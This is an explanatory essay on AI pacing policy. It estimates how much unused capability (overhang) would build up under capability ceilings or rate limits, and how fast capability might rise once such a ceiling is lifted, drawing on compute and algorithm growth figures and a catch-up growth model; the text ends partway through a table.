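# Do AI capability ceilings store up a sudden jump? Overhang under ceilings and rate limits

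## What are capability ceilings, rate limits and overhangs?

A capability ceiling is a rule that no AI system may exceed a fixed level of capability until the people responsible for the rule change it. A rate limit is looser because it lets capability keep rising, but no faster than a set pace. As of December 2026, both are proposals rather than law, though the heads of some of the largest AI companies argue for one or the other. An overhang is the unused potential that may build up under such a rule. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so after a few years developers may be able to build something much stronger than the rule allows. Critics of ceilings worry that capability will jump suddenly when the rule ends.

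### What makes AI systems more capable

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which developers build in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. In post-training, developers refine it with worked examples and with rewards for correct answers. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

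An AI model's capability depends on a handful of inputs. One is computation, or "compute", the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out in training. Spending matters largely because it buys chips. Another input is algorithms, which include model designs, training methods and recipes for mixing data. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same number of operations. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take chips.

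AI has recently become an input to its own development, since AI companies hand much of their coding to their own models. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) lists automated labour as an input alongside human labour, training compute and experiment compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as the main reason progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists several slower loops, in which better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, which all help produce the next model.

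Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, or *E* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the number of operations and *A* is the algorithms' efficiency relative to some starting date. A company that gets ten times the chips and makes its algorithms ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. This is an increase of two orders of magnitude, or two factors of ten. Orders of magnitude are a convenient unit for what follows because the contributions of chips and algorithms add up on a logarithmic scale (log *E* = log *C* + log *A*).

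### Limits on capability and limits on compute

A capability ceiling differs from a compute cap, which limits how much computation may go into training a model. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model under the same compute cap, whereas under a capability ceiling they reduce the computation needed to reach the ceiling.

Suppose, for illustration, that a compute cap allows 10²⁶ operations per training run and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, so capability has risen without anyone breaking the rule. Now replace the cap with a capability ceiling, set at the level that the original run of 10²⁶ operations reached. After two years of the same algorithmic progress, the best legal model is no more capable, but a developer can build it with about 1.1 × 10²⁵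 operations, a ninth of the original amount. More companies can afford to reach the ceiling, and the leading company has methods and chips that it may not fully use.

Larsen and Dean's own proposal is similar to the compute cap. They would limit the share of a company's computation used to make models more capable. In their main estimate, the limit is 15 percent; the imaginary company in their example starts at 64 percent. The remaining computation would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. Because the rule restricts an input to progress, nobody has to decide in advance which level of capability is too high.

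### The gap behind the rule

Under any limit on capability, the overhang is the gap between two frontiers. The permitted frontier is the highest capability that the rule allows at a given time. The feasible frontier is the highest capability that developers could reach at that time, given some months of work, if the rule were gone. AI Impacts suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, but effective compute is a better measure once algorithms are taken into account.

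Part of the gap is compute overhang, which comes from existing chips that developers are not allowed to use to advance capability. The rest is algorithmic overhang, which comes from better training methods that researchers know about but have not used at full scale. If usable chips and algorithmic efficiency have each grown tenfold under a capability ceiling, the overhang is two orders of magnitude, one from each source. Under a compute cap, developers use algorithmic improvements as they find them, so the overhang is mainly unused chips.

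The table shows the simplest case. Without a limit, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The ceiling holds capability at its starting level, and the rate limit lets it grow by half an order of magnitude a year. All figures are orders of magnitude above the starting point.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ceiling: permitted frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
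| Ceiling: overhang | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rate limit: permitted frontier | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rate limit: overhang | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The overhang rows depend on the large assumption that the feasible frontier keeps rising at its old pace, however the rule affects actual models. AI Impacts doubts this, partly because developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. The table also doesn't show how many months developers would need to build a working system that closes a gap of three orders of magnitude.

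### From "hardware overhang" to "pacing"

The idea of an overhang is older than any proposal to limit AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing how quickly AI might pass from human level to something far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the original sense, in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Many copies could then be running almost as soon as the first. This overhang comes from hardware advancing faster than software, not from a rule holding AI back. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes software instead, describing new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier ones did.

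These older definitions concern the hardware needed to *run* AI models, which is far less than the hardware needed to train them. One reader of the AI Impacts essay guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about eight chips could run it.

The term's meaning then drifted. The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its writer's friends gave different definitions when asked, and it recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time. Its best candidate for a standard definition shifts the subject from running AI to training it. Under that definition, a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

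In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Several essayists objected that a pause would only store up faster progress for later. AI Impacts took up the objection that September, with a definition under which the size of an overhang depends on how far the leading labs could raise capability in a short time "if they wanted to and were allowed to". The new phrase "were allowed to" meant that an overhang, previously understood as an accident of technological history, could also be a side effect of a law.

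By 2026, people were talking less about pausing AI and more about "pacing" it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave two reasons. Companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capability beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked for the means to impose a ceiling or rate limit if needed, rather than for the ceiling or limit itself.

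Pacing does not yet have a settled meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development proceeds, from a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it. Leicht adds that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Amodei likewise denies that pacing means halting, and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the *rate* of unchecked progress. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear, and a ceiling with a planned end would also satisfy that definition.

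Amodei's later suggestions are closer to a rate limit. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period lengthens each cycle of AI helping to build better AI, but it doesn't set a maximum capability level or an exact pace.

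### A ceiling proposed in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) contains the clearest current proposal for something like a ceiling. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. Pachocki thinks most of modern AI's intelligence comes from training better predictors, and that other techniques mostly harness the result. On that view, a single number from pretraining can be an early sign of new abilities.

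Log-perplexity, as Raschka explains, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that a model gave to each actual next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage. OpenAI has published this figure for its own models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest ones. A score of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was 37 percent, and a score of 0.8 means it was 45 percent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" somewhere around 0.68 to 0.7, or roughly 50 percent, but does not know what they will be.

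Pachocki therefore asks developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the present practice of checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, forming a series of ceilings. How long each ceiling stayed in place would depend on the progress of safety research, whereas a rate limit sets the pace in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea at once, although Pachocki has not said where the first limit should lie or when it should begin.

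A limit on perplexity is only roughly a limit on capability, because post-training can improve a model without changing its pretraining score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that almost all the company's progress in that period came from other sources. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measures this effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could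 at best halve the speed of progress.

Comparing companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. This would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct for. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's wording allow such corrections, and a strict capability ceiling would need them.

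### The overhang argument

A different objection came up within hours. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, called restrictions on the models that companies may train an incomplete way of pacing AI, since the companies would keep accumulating algorithmic progress in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the worry, though they support the proposal. In full, the argument behind it has three premises:

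1. While a ceiling holds, chips and algorithms keep improving, so the feasible frontier moves further and further above the permitted one.
2. The ceiling then ends abruptly, through repeal, expiry, evasion or open defiance, and developers can quickly turn the accumulated stock into more capable systems. The result is catch-up growth, meaning progress faster than the old trend until developers have regained some or all of the lost ground.
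3. A given gain in capability is more dangerous when it arrives in a rush than when it arrives steadily.

If all three are true, a ceiling replaces a steady rise with a later and more dangerous jump.

The second premise combines a political claim with an engineering one, and AI Impacts makes clear that the argument needs both. If a ceiling lasts, or if governments raise it gradually, it does not matter how fast developers could have moved without it. If developers can only resume at their old speed, an abrupt repeal causes no jump. The third premise matters most for what forecasters call the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts considers time especially valuable near the most dangerous levels of capability, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer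 idea of what they are dealing with.

Opponents of ceilings often draw a stronger conclusion, that a ceiling is worse than no limit at all. The premises are not enough to support this, because a ceiling also delays dangerous systems. The harm of the later jump would have to outweigh the benefit of whatever people manage to do with the extra time.

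## How much unused capacity builds up while a ceiling holds?

The overhang argument starts from the premise that the feasible frontier keeps rising while a ceiling holds the permitted frontier still. How wide the gap becomes follows from the definition of effective compute, *E* = *C* × *A*. In orders of magnitude,

overhang = log₁₀ (feasible *E* ÷ permitted *E*) = log₁₀ (growth in *C*) + log₁₀ (growth in *A*)

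Here *C* and *A* describe what a developer could use without the rule. The second step assumes that the best models were exactly at the ceiling when it took effect, so permitted *E* does not change.

### A two-year ceiling

Suppose a ceiling takes effect now and lasts two years. The most recent growth rate for chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For algorithms, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, after two years a developer has 6.25 times the computing power and algorithms that are about 12 times as efficient. Feasible effective compute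 is then about 77 times the permitted amount, an overhang of 1.9 orders of magnitude.

Now suppose the ceiling holds chip sales at their first-day level and stops growth in the computing power for experiments. The stock of chips still rises, because each quarter's sales add to the existing chips. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time, all existing chips amount to about 1.1 years of sales at the current pace, so two years of flat sales multiply the stock by 2.8. Even if sales fell by half at once, the stock would nearly double over those two years. Few of these chips would become useless in the meantime. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years.

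Algorithms also keep improving in this slower case, but by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed ratio. After two years they are 3.5 times as efficient instead of 12 times.

| After a two-year ceiling | Inputs at trend | Inputs slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable chips | 6.25× | 2.8× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 12× | 3.5× |
| Feasible ÷ permitted effective compute | 77× | 10× |
| Overhang (orders of magnitude) | 1.9 | 1.0 |

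So holding sales and experiments flat cuts the overhang by only about half. Preventing an overhang altogether would mean stopping both chip deliveries and research, which a ceiling on capability does not require.

### What the growth figures measure

Epoch AI has published several other growth rates that seem to bear on the overhang, and multiplying them together is tempting. They overlap, however.

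The 2.5-fold figure is the growth in the flow of new chips worldwide, measured by the peak number of arithmetic operations they can perform. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The figure covers everyone's chips, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

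A leading company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of it. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which Whitfill and colleagues cite, put growth in the computation used for frontier training runs at four- to fivefold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that spending on compute is still rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a leading company's usable chips grew 4.5-fold a year while the ceiling held, they would add 1.3 orders of magnitude over two years instead of 0.8, and the overhang at trend would be 2.4 orders of magnitude.

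A second figure concerns inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because memory and the links between chips often limit agents more than arithmetic does, and newer chips have improved in those respects too. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) builds an index that counts all three. The 4.6-fold figure therefore describes the same chips as the 2.5-fold figure, but measures their capacity for a different job. It is of little use for estimating the largest training run those chips could support, but it helps to estimate how much AI labour a company could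 put to work under a ceiling.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, or about 170-fold over two years. In one example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

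A fall of 170-fold is 2.2 orders of magnitude, close to the overhang at trend, but the match is partly a coincidence. Roodman and Bye measure what a customer pays to *run* AI of fixed ability. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, or grown 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That leaves a fall of about tenfold a year from other causes, such as better training, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and competition between sellers. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be subsidy.

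The rate also depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye get 7 to 10-fold a year for games and 16 to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several earlier estimates, which differ even more. One ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and another is 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A capability ceiling imposed at the current frontier would hold AI at a new level. If the rate of decline slowed steadily between those two points, the price of ceiling-level AI would fall about 350-fold over two years. This is probably an overestimate, because part of the early fall comes from companies losing the premium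 they charge for being first, and under a ceiling no stronger model would arrive to end that premium. Competitors would still catch up, though, because better algorithms would make the ceiling cheaper to reach.

Two numbers are enough to estimate the overhang, one for chips and one for training algorithms. Multiplying the three Epoch AI figures would overstate it, because that would count the same chips three times and treat falling prices as if they enlarged training runs. The result would be growth of 150-fold a year and an overhang of more than four orders of magnitude after two years.

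### Would companies go on buying chips?

A ceiling removes one reason to buy chips, which is to train a stronger model than anyone else has. Customers would still want to use the models that the rule allows, and they currently want more than companies can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Leaders of most major AI companies say they would buy more chips if they could get them. The tightest constraint in late 2025 was probably high-bandwidth memory, which mostly comes from three manufacturers. Chip orders could therefore fall considerably before chip sales did.

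The falling price of ceiling-level AI works in the other direction. Without a ceiling, when last year's AI gets cheaper, customers can spend the savings on this year's better model. Under a ceiling, they can only buy more of the same. If its price drops 13-fold in a year, they must use 13 times as much just to keep companies' revenue level. At trend, chip sales measured in computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold, so spending on chips grows 1.9-fold. For revenue to keep up with that spending, customers would need to use about 25 times as much AI each year. This may be possible for one year, since agents use far more computation than chatbots, but it seems unlikely to last.

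The amount of unused capacity also depends on how long investors expect a ceiling to last. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and some of that money is a bet on future models. A ceiling that looked permanent would remove the reason for that bet, but one that everyone expected to end in two years might encourage it, because the company with the most chips on the day of repeal would have a head start. If so, temporary ceilings, which seem easiest to accept politically, would discourage stockpiling the least unless governments also limited chip production.

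Sales would probably hold up at first and grow more slowly later. For a two-year ceiling, the dispute about sales matters less than its prominence suggests. The number of chips would reach 6.25 times its starting level if sales grew at trend and 2.8 times if they stayed flat, a gap of about a third of an order of magnitude. After four years, the gap would be about 0.9 orders of magnitude.

### What happens to algorithms

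Whitfill and colleagues set out to study what would happen to AI progress if companies could no longer expand their computing power so quickly, rather than the effects of ceilings. They measure capability using the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

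Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *C* × *A*, through some function that the data must reveal. Algorithms improve through research, and the only input to research is the computing power spent on experiments. With *X* for that computing power, their equation amounts to

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *X*^λ ÷ *A*^β

where *k*, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress. But *A* appears in the denominator, so the better the algorithms already are, the more experiments the next improvement takes. Progress at a steady percentage rate therefore requires *X* to keep growing, and in the long run *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *X* in logarithmic terms.

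The time horizon and research computing both grew at steady rates in the past. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in computing power, if training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research computing. Halving the growth in computing power would then halve the growth in the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028, they found that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For the same tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. Progress has sped up since they wrote, so the dates look late, but the link between computing power and progress is what matters for a ceiling.

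The derivation implies that the time horizon follows a power law in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families and benchmarks, and for 95 percent after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was ideal. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The overhang of 1.9 orders of magnitude in the trend case therefore corresponds to tasks about seven times as long. The data points level off somewhat at the top, and the evidence covers only two families. Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive.

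In this model, a ceiling stops the final training run from growing but doesn't limit experiments, provided that each experimental system stays below the ceiling. It also frees some chips for experiments, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a ceiling-level model. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research computing, so moving that entire share to experiments would increase their computing by only about 11 percent.

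If companies instead stopped adding computing power for experiments, progress in algorithms would slow but not stop. With β = 1, *A* rises by the same absolute amount every year, which produces the 3.5-fold gain in the slowed case above. Other values of β change the gain only moderately, from about fivefold at β = 0.5 to 2.5-fold at β = 2.

Companies would have a commercial reason to keep experimenting under a ceiling, because they can compete on price even when they cannot compete on capability. A method that lets a developer reach the ceiling with a tenth of the chips would usually also let it go well past the ceiling with all of them. However, the equation may overestimate the overhang. It assumes that improvements found in small experiments will work in a training run far larger than anyone has been allowed to try, and some will fail at that scale. It also leaves out AI Impacts' point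 that developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. Including this would make the estimated overhang smaller.

### AI researchers of fixed strength

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out, so they also assume there can be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. That choice was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

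A ceiling would stop the AI that does this work from getting stronger, so each generation of models would no longer speed up the arrival of the next. The feasible frontier would therefore rise more slowly than it would without the ceiling. The overhang at the end would be smaller than the progress the ceiling prevented, and some of the delay would be permanent.

But the frozen AI still works, and companies can run more and more copies of it. We can estimate the effect from an appendix to the paper by Whitfill and colleagues, which replaces *X* with a mixture of experiments and labour. It quotes estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two thirds of the weight and put λ/β at about 0.95. The labour there is human. If AI does it instead, and the number of copies grows with agentic inference capacity, 4.6-fold a year, while computing power for experiments grows 2.5-fold, algorithms would improve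 about 3.5-fold a year. That is as fast as in the past, although no individual AI researcher gets any better. With experiments as the only input, the figure would be 2.4-fold.

The number of copies could grow much faster than that. If the price of ceiling-level AI fell 13-fold a year and a company spent 1.9 times as much on it each year, its AI workforce would grow about 25-fold a year. Under the same formula, algorithms would then improve about tenfold a year, and if chips stay on trend, the overhang after two years would be 2.8 orders of magnitude.

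That last result is doubtful because the formula lets labour replace experiments without limit. After two years the company would have more than 600 times as many AI researchers, none more capable than the first, sharing about six times the computing power for experiments. In practice, many of them might spend their time waiting for results, in which case the original model, where extra labour adds nothing, would be more accurate. Nobody has tested which model fits, since no company has yet had such a workforce.

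### What existing models could already do

Nobody knows exactly what a given model can do, so the permitted frontier is less certain than the discussion so far has assumed. A test shows what the model achieved with the instructions, tools and running time that the testers gave it, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. Users may later find that the same model does better if it works for longer, checks its own answers, or divides a job among many copies.

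The effect of better ways of using a model on the overhang depends on what the ceiling covers. If it covers only the model as it was on the day of testing, companies can legally use these methods to raise actual capability above the intended level, so less unused capacity builds up. If it covers whole systems, including the tools and the number of copies, companies are not allowed to deploy a method that would exceed it, and that method adds to the algorithmic overhang, possibly by a large amount. Given the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found, a technique that doubled an existing model's time horizon would be equivalent to about two thirds of an order of magnitude of effective compute, and it would be available immediately, without a new training run.

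A regulator cannot rule out such techniques by testing, because the best one may not have been invented yet. The starting overhang is therefore probably above zero, even if the worked example defines it as zero. The 3.5-fold rate for algorithms already includes post-training improvements, so adding a separate allowance for every new technique would count some of them twice.

### A range for the overhang

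For a two-year ceiling that starts now, the cases above give an overhang of roughly one to three orders of magnitude, with a middle estimate of about two. The low end assumes that chip sales and experiments stop growing. The high end requires chip sales to stay on trend and a vast AI workforce to speed up research. Once developers have had time to build the systems, this overhang could let AI manage tasks about 3 to 23 times as long as those it can manage at the ceiling.

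The estimate depends most on the pace of algorithmic progress. Under reasonable assumptions, chips add about 0.5 to 1.3 orders of magnitude to the overhang, a spread of less than one. Even the past rate of algorithmic progress is poorly known. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year. That uncertainty alone would put the overhang at trend anywhere between 1.4 and 3.9 orders of magnitude. The future rate depends on whether thousands of AI researchers of fixed ability can keep finding better methods while sharing a limited supply of experiments.

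## How fast would capability rise after a ceiling is lifted?

An overhang of two orders of magnitude describes what developers could build given time. The overhang argument also needs them to build it quickly.

### Resumption, catch-up or jump

Suppose a ceiling holds for a year and then ends overnight. Developers might continue from the old level at the old pace (plain resumption), so that all later advances arrive a year late. They might progress faster than before (catch-up growth), so that the delay gradually shrinks. Or capability might jump, within weeks, to where it would have been without the ceiling.

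AI Impacts treats the resumption and the jump as two simplified models of progress and places the truth "somewhere in the middle", but doesn't know where. The answer also affects how much a company loses by pausing on its own. A six-month pause would take six months off its lead if progress simply resumed, but almost nothing if capability jumped.

To see what determines whether capability would jump, AI Impacts suggests imagining a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, about five years before GPT-4 came out. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers in 2018 lacked only computing power, and a developer who suddenly gets enough of it can make a jump in capability. If the result would have been much worse, they also lacked know-how, which takes time to acquire however many chips they have. The same question applies to a run of 10²⁸ operations today compared with one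 a few years from now, but nobody has done either experiment.

Developers under a ceiling would have an advantage over the imaginary team of 2018, because they can look for better methods while they wait. They would still lack the knowledge that comes only from building models above the ceiling.

### What takes time

The length of a training run is its number of operations divided by the number that the chips complete per second. In the two-year example with inputs on trend, a developer ends up with 6.25 times the computing power and algorithms that are 12 times as efficient. If the last run before the ceiling took three months, a run with 6.25 times as many operations would also take three months. A one-month run would still produce a model with about 26 times the effective compute of a ceiling-level model, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, compared with 1.9 for the three-month run. Training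 time therefore rules out a jump within days, but capability could still rise a lot within about three months.

More chips would shorten the run, but only if they are already installed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds about a year to the lead time. Moving chips from other work is quicker. Epoch AI thinks leading companies could raise training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way, even if their total stock grew more slowly. Extra AI researchers can do little for a run already under way.

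They can do much more for the engineering. Thousands of chips have to work as one system and constantly exchange results, so a fault in one part can stall the rest, and adding chips makes the system harder to run. But most of the work is writing and fixing software, and the takeoff period is defined as starting when AI can do all of that. Developers can also practice while the ceiling is in place by training permitted models across all their chips.

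Untested methods are a harder problem. When a ceiling is lifted, a developer will have tried many of its new ideas only in small experiments, and AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become useful only at larger scales. Still, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives some reason to expect a good supply of usable ideas. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations found in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimates the computing power used to develop each, and concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

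However, the list of 36 methods leaves out ideas that did well in small tests but failed in large ones. A developer with two years' worth of untried methods would not know which of them would fail.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds this difficulty into a model of AI research. Small experiments produce a gain, and some share of it carries over to a full-scale run. Of that, some share improves real work rather than just test scores. Developers find out fairly quickly whether a gain carries over to full scale, so AI can learn to predict it. Real usefulness is harder to measure, and ronbodkin assumes that AI's judgement of it improves only a sixth as fast. This one assumption moves the end of the takeoff period from June 2027 to February 2029. The slower rate is a guess, and the model contains no ceiling, but methods stored behind a ceiling would have to get through the same two filters.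 More chips would let a developer test several methods at intermediate sizes at once, and more AI researchers would help it choose which to test.

Chips and AI researchers can also partly relieve a shortage of data, because models can generate practice problems and worked answers, and other models can filter them. But chips and researchers can't supply a record of what happens when people use a stronger model for real work. ronbodkin cites an argument by Tom Reed that most of the data needed for superintelligence, outside coding, will come only from using AI throughout the economy. During a ceiling, people's use of permitted models would provide some of this data, but mostly about tasks those models can do.

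Training models in sequence is the part of the process that extra resources shorten least. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it cannot say how much better. Suppose a developer closes an overhang of two orders of magnitude in two equal steps. If each run takes three months, and the developer spends three months between them studying the first model and correcting mistakes, the second model is ready after nine months. If AI does most of the studying and each stage takes one month, the second model is ready after three. More chips and AI researchers shorten the stages, but the developer still has to learn from the first model before training the second. A developer could skip the intermediate model to save time, but would risk wasting the larger run.

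Larsen and colleagues think "very quick catch-up growth" could follow if companies relaxed a limit on pretraining perplexity or one of them broke it, perhaps bringing capability close to the original trend. They are analysing a limit that holds for at least the next few months. In a few months a developer misses perhaps one generation of models, so it has little to catch up on from the models it skipped. After several years the overhang would be much larger, but developers would also have skipped many more intermediate models.

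### An equation for the climb

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how catch-up growth follows from rising compute. The model covers the takeoff period. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share used for capability research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research responds to compute. The function φ(*F*) represents how much AI speeds up its own development, so the same compute produces faster research when the company has a better model.

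In Gan's pause, capability research stops (*x* = 0) while *K* keeps growing. When research restarts, the company has more compute than before, and it passes through every later level of capability faster than it would have without the pause.

Gan's example of this uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and some illustrative values. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, so quadrupling compute doubles research speed. In the example, the company pauses for the first 12 months.

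1. Because compute doubles every six months and research speed goes with its square root, research speed for a given model doubles every 12 months. After *t* months it is 2^(*t*/12) times its starting value.
2. Take the research that the company would do in the first 12 months at full speed as one unit. The research done between month *a* and month *b* is then 2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12) units.
3. Without a pause, the climb takes 18 months, so it requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units. The help from AI depends only on the level reached, so a later climb requires the same 1.83 units.
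4. With a pause until month 12, the climb ends at the month *T* for which 2^(*T*/12) − 2 = 1.83. This gives 2^(*T*/12) = 3.83, and *T* = 12 × log₂ 3.83 = 23.2.

The climb therefore takes 11.2 months instead of 18. The company finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12, so it regains a little more than half of the lost time.

The table compares this result with a plain resumption and a jump in the same scenario.

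| | Capability just after month 12 | End of the takeoff period | Months from the end of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.29 | Month 18 | – |
| Plain resumption | 0 | Month 30 | 18 |
| Catch-up growth (Gan) | 0 | Month 23.2 | 11.2 |
| Jump to the old trend | 0.29 | Month 18 | 6 |

When the pause ends, the company's best model is no better than it was a year earlier, but research then goes twice as fast as it would have at that level without the pause. This speedup shrinks as capability rises, because a company that never paused would also have gained compute by the time it reached higher levels. By the end of the climb, research is about 1.35 times as fast as it would have been at the same level. The company starts the climb 12 months behind where it would have been without the pause, and is six months behind when it is halfway up the capability scale.

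This is faster growth, not an instant jump. Growth is still fast at the highest levels, since the company crosses the upper half of the scale in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Gan focuses mainly on the risk of catastrophe, which the pause can raise or lower depending on when it comes.

### Sharper and gentler releases

Gan's equation also lets us change one assumption at a time. Each row below keeps the full-speed takeoff period at 18 months. Unless noted otherwise, the pause lasts for the first 12 months.

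| Assumption changed | End of the takeoff period | Remaining delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 23.2 | 5.2 |
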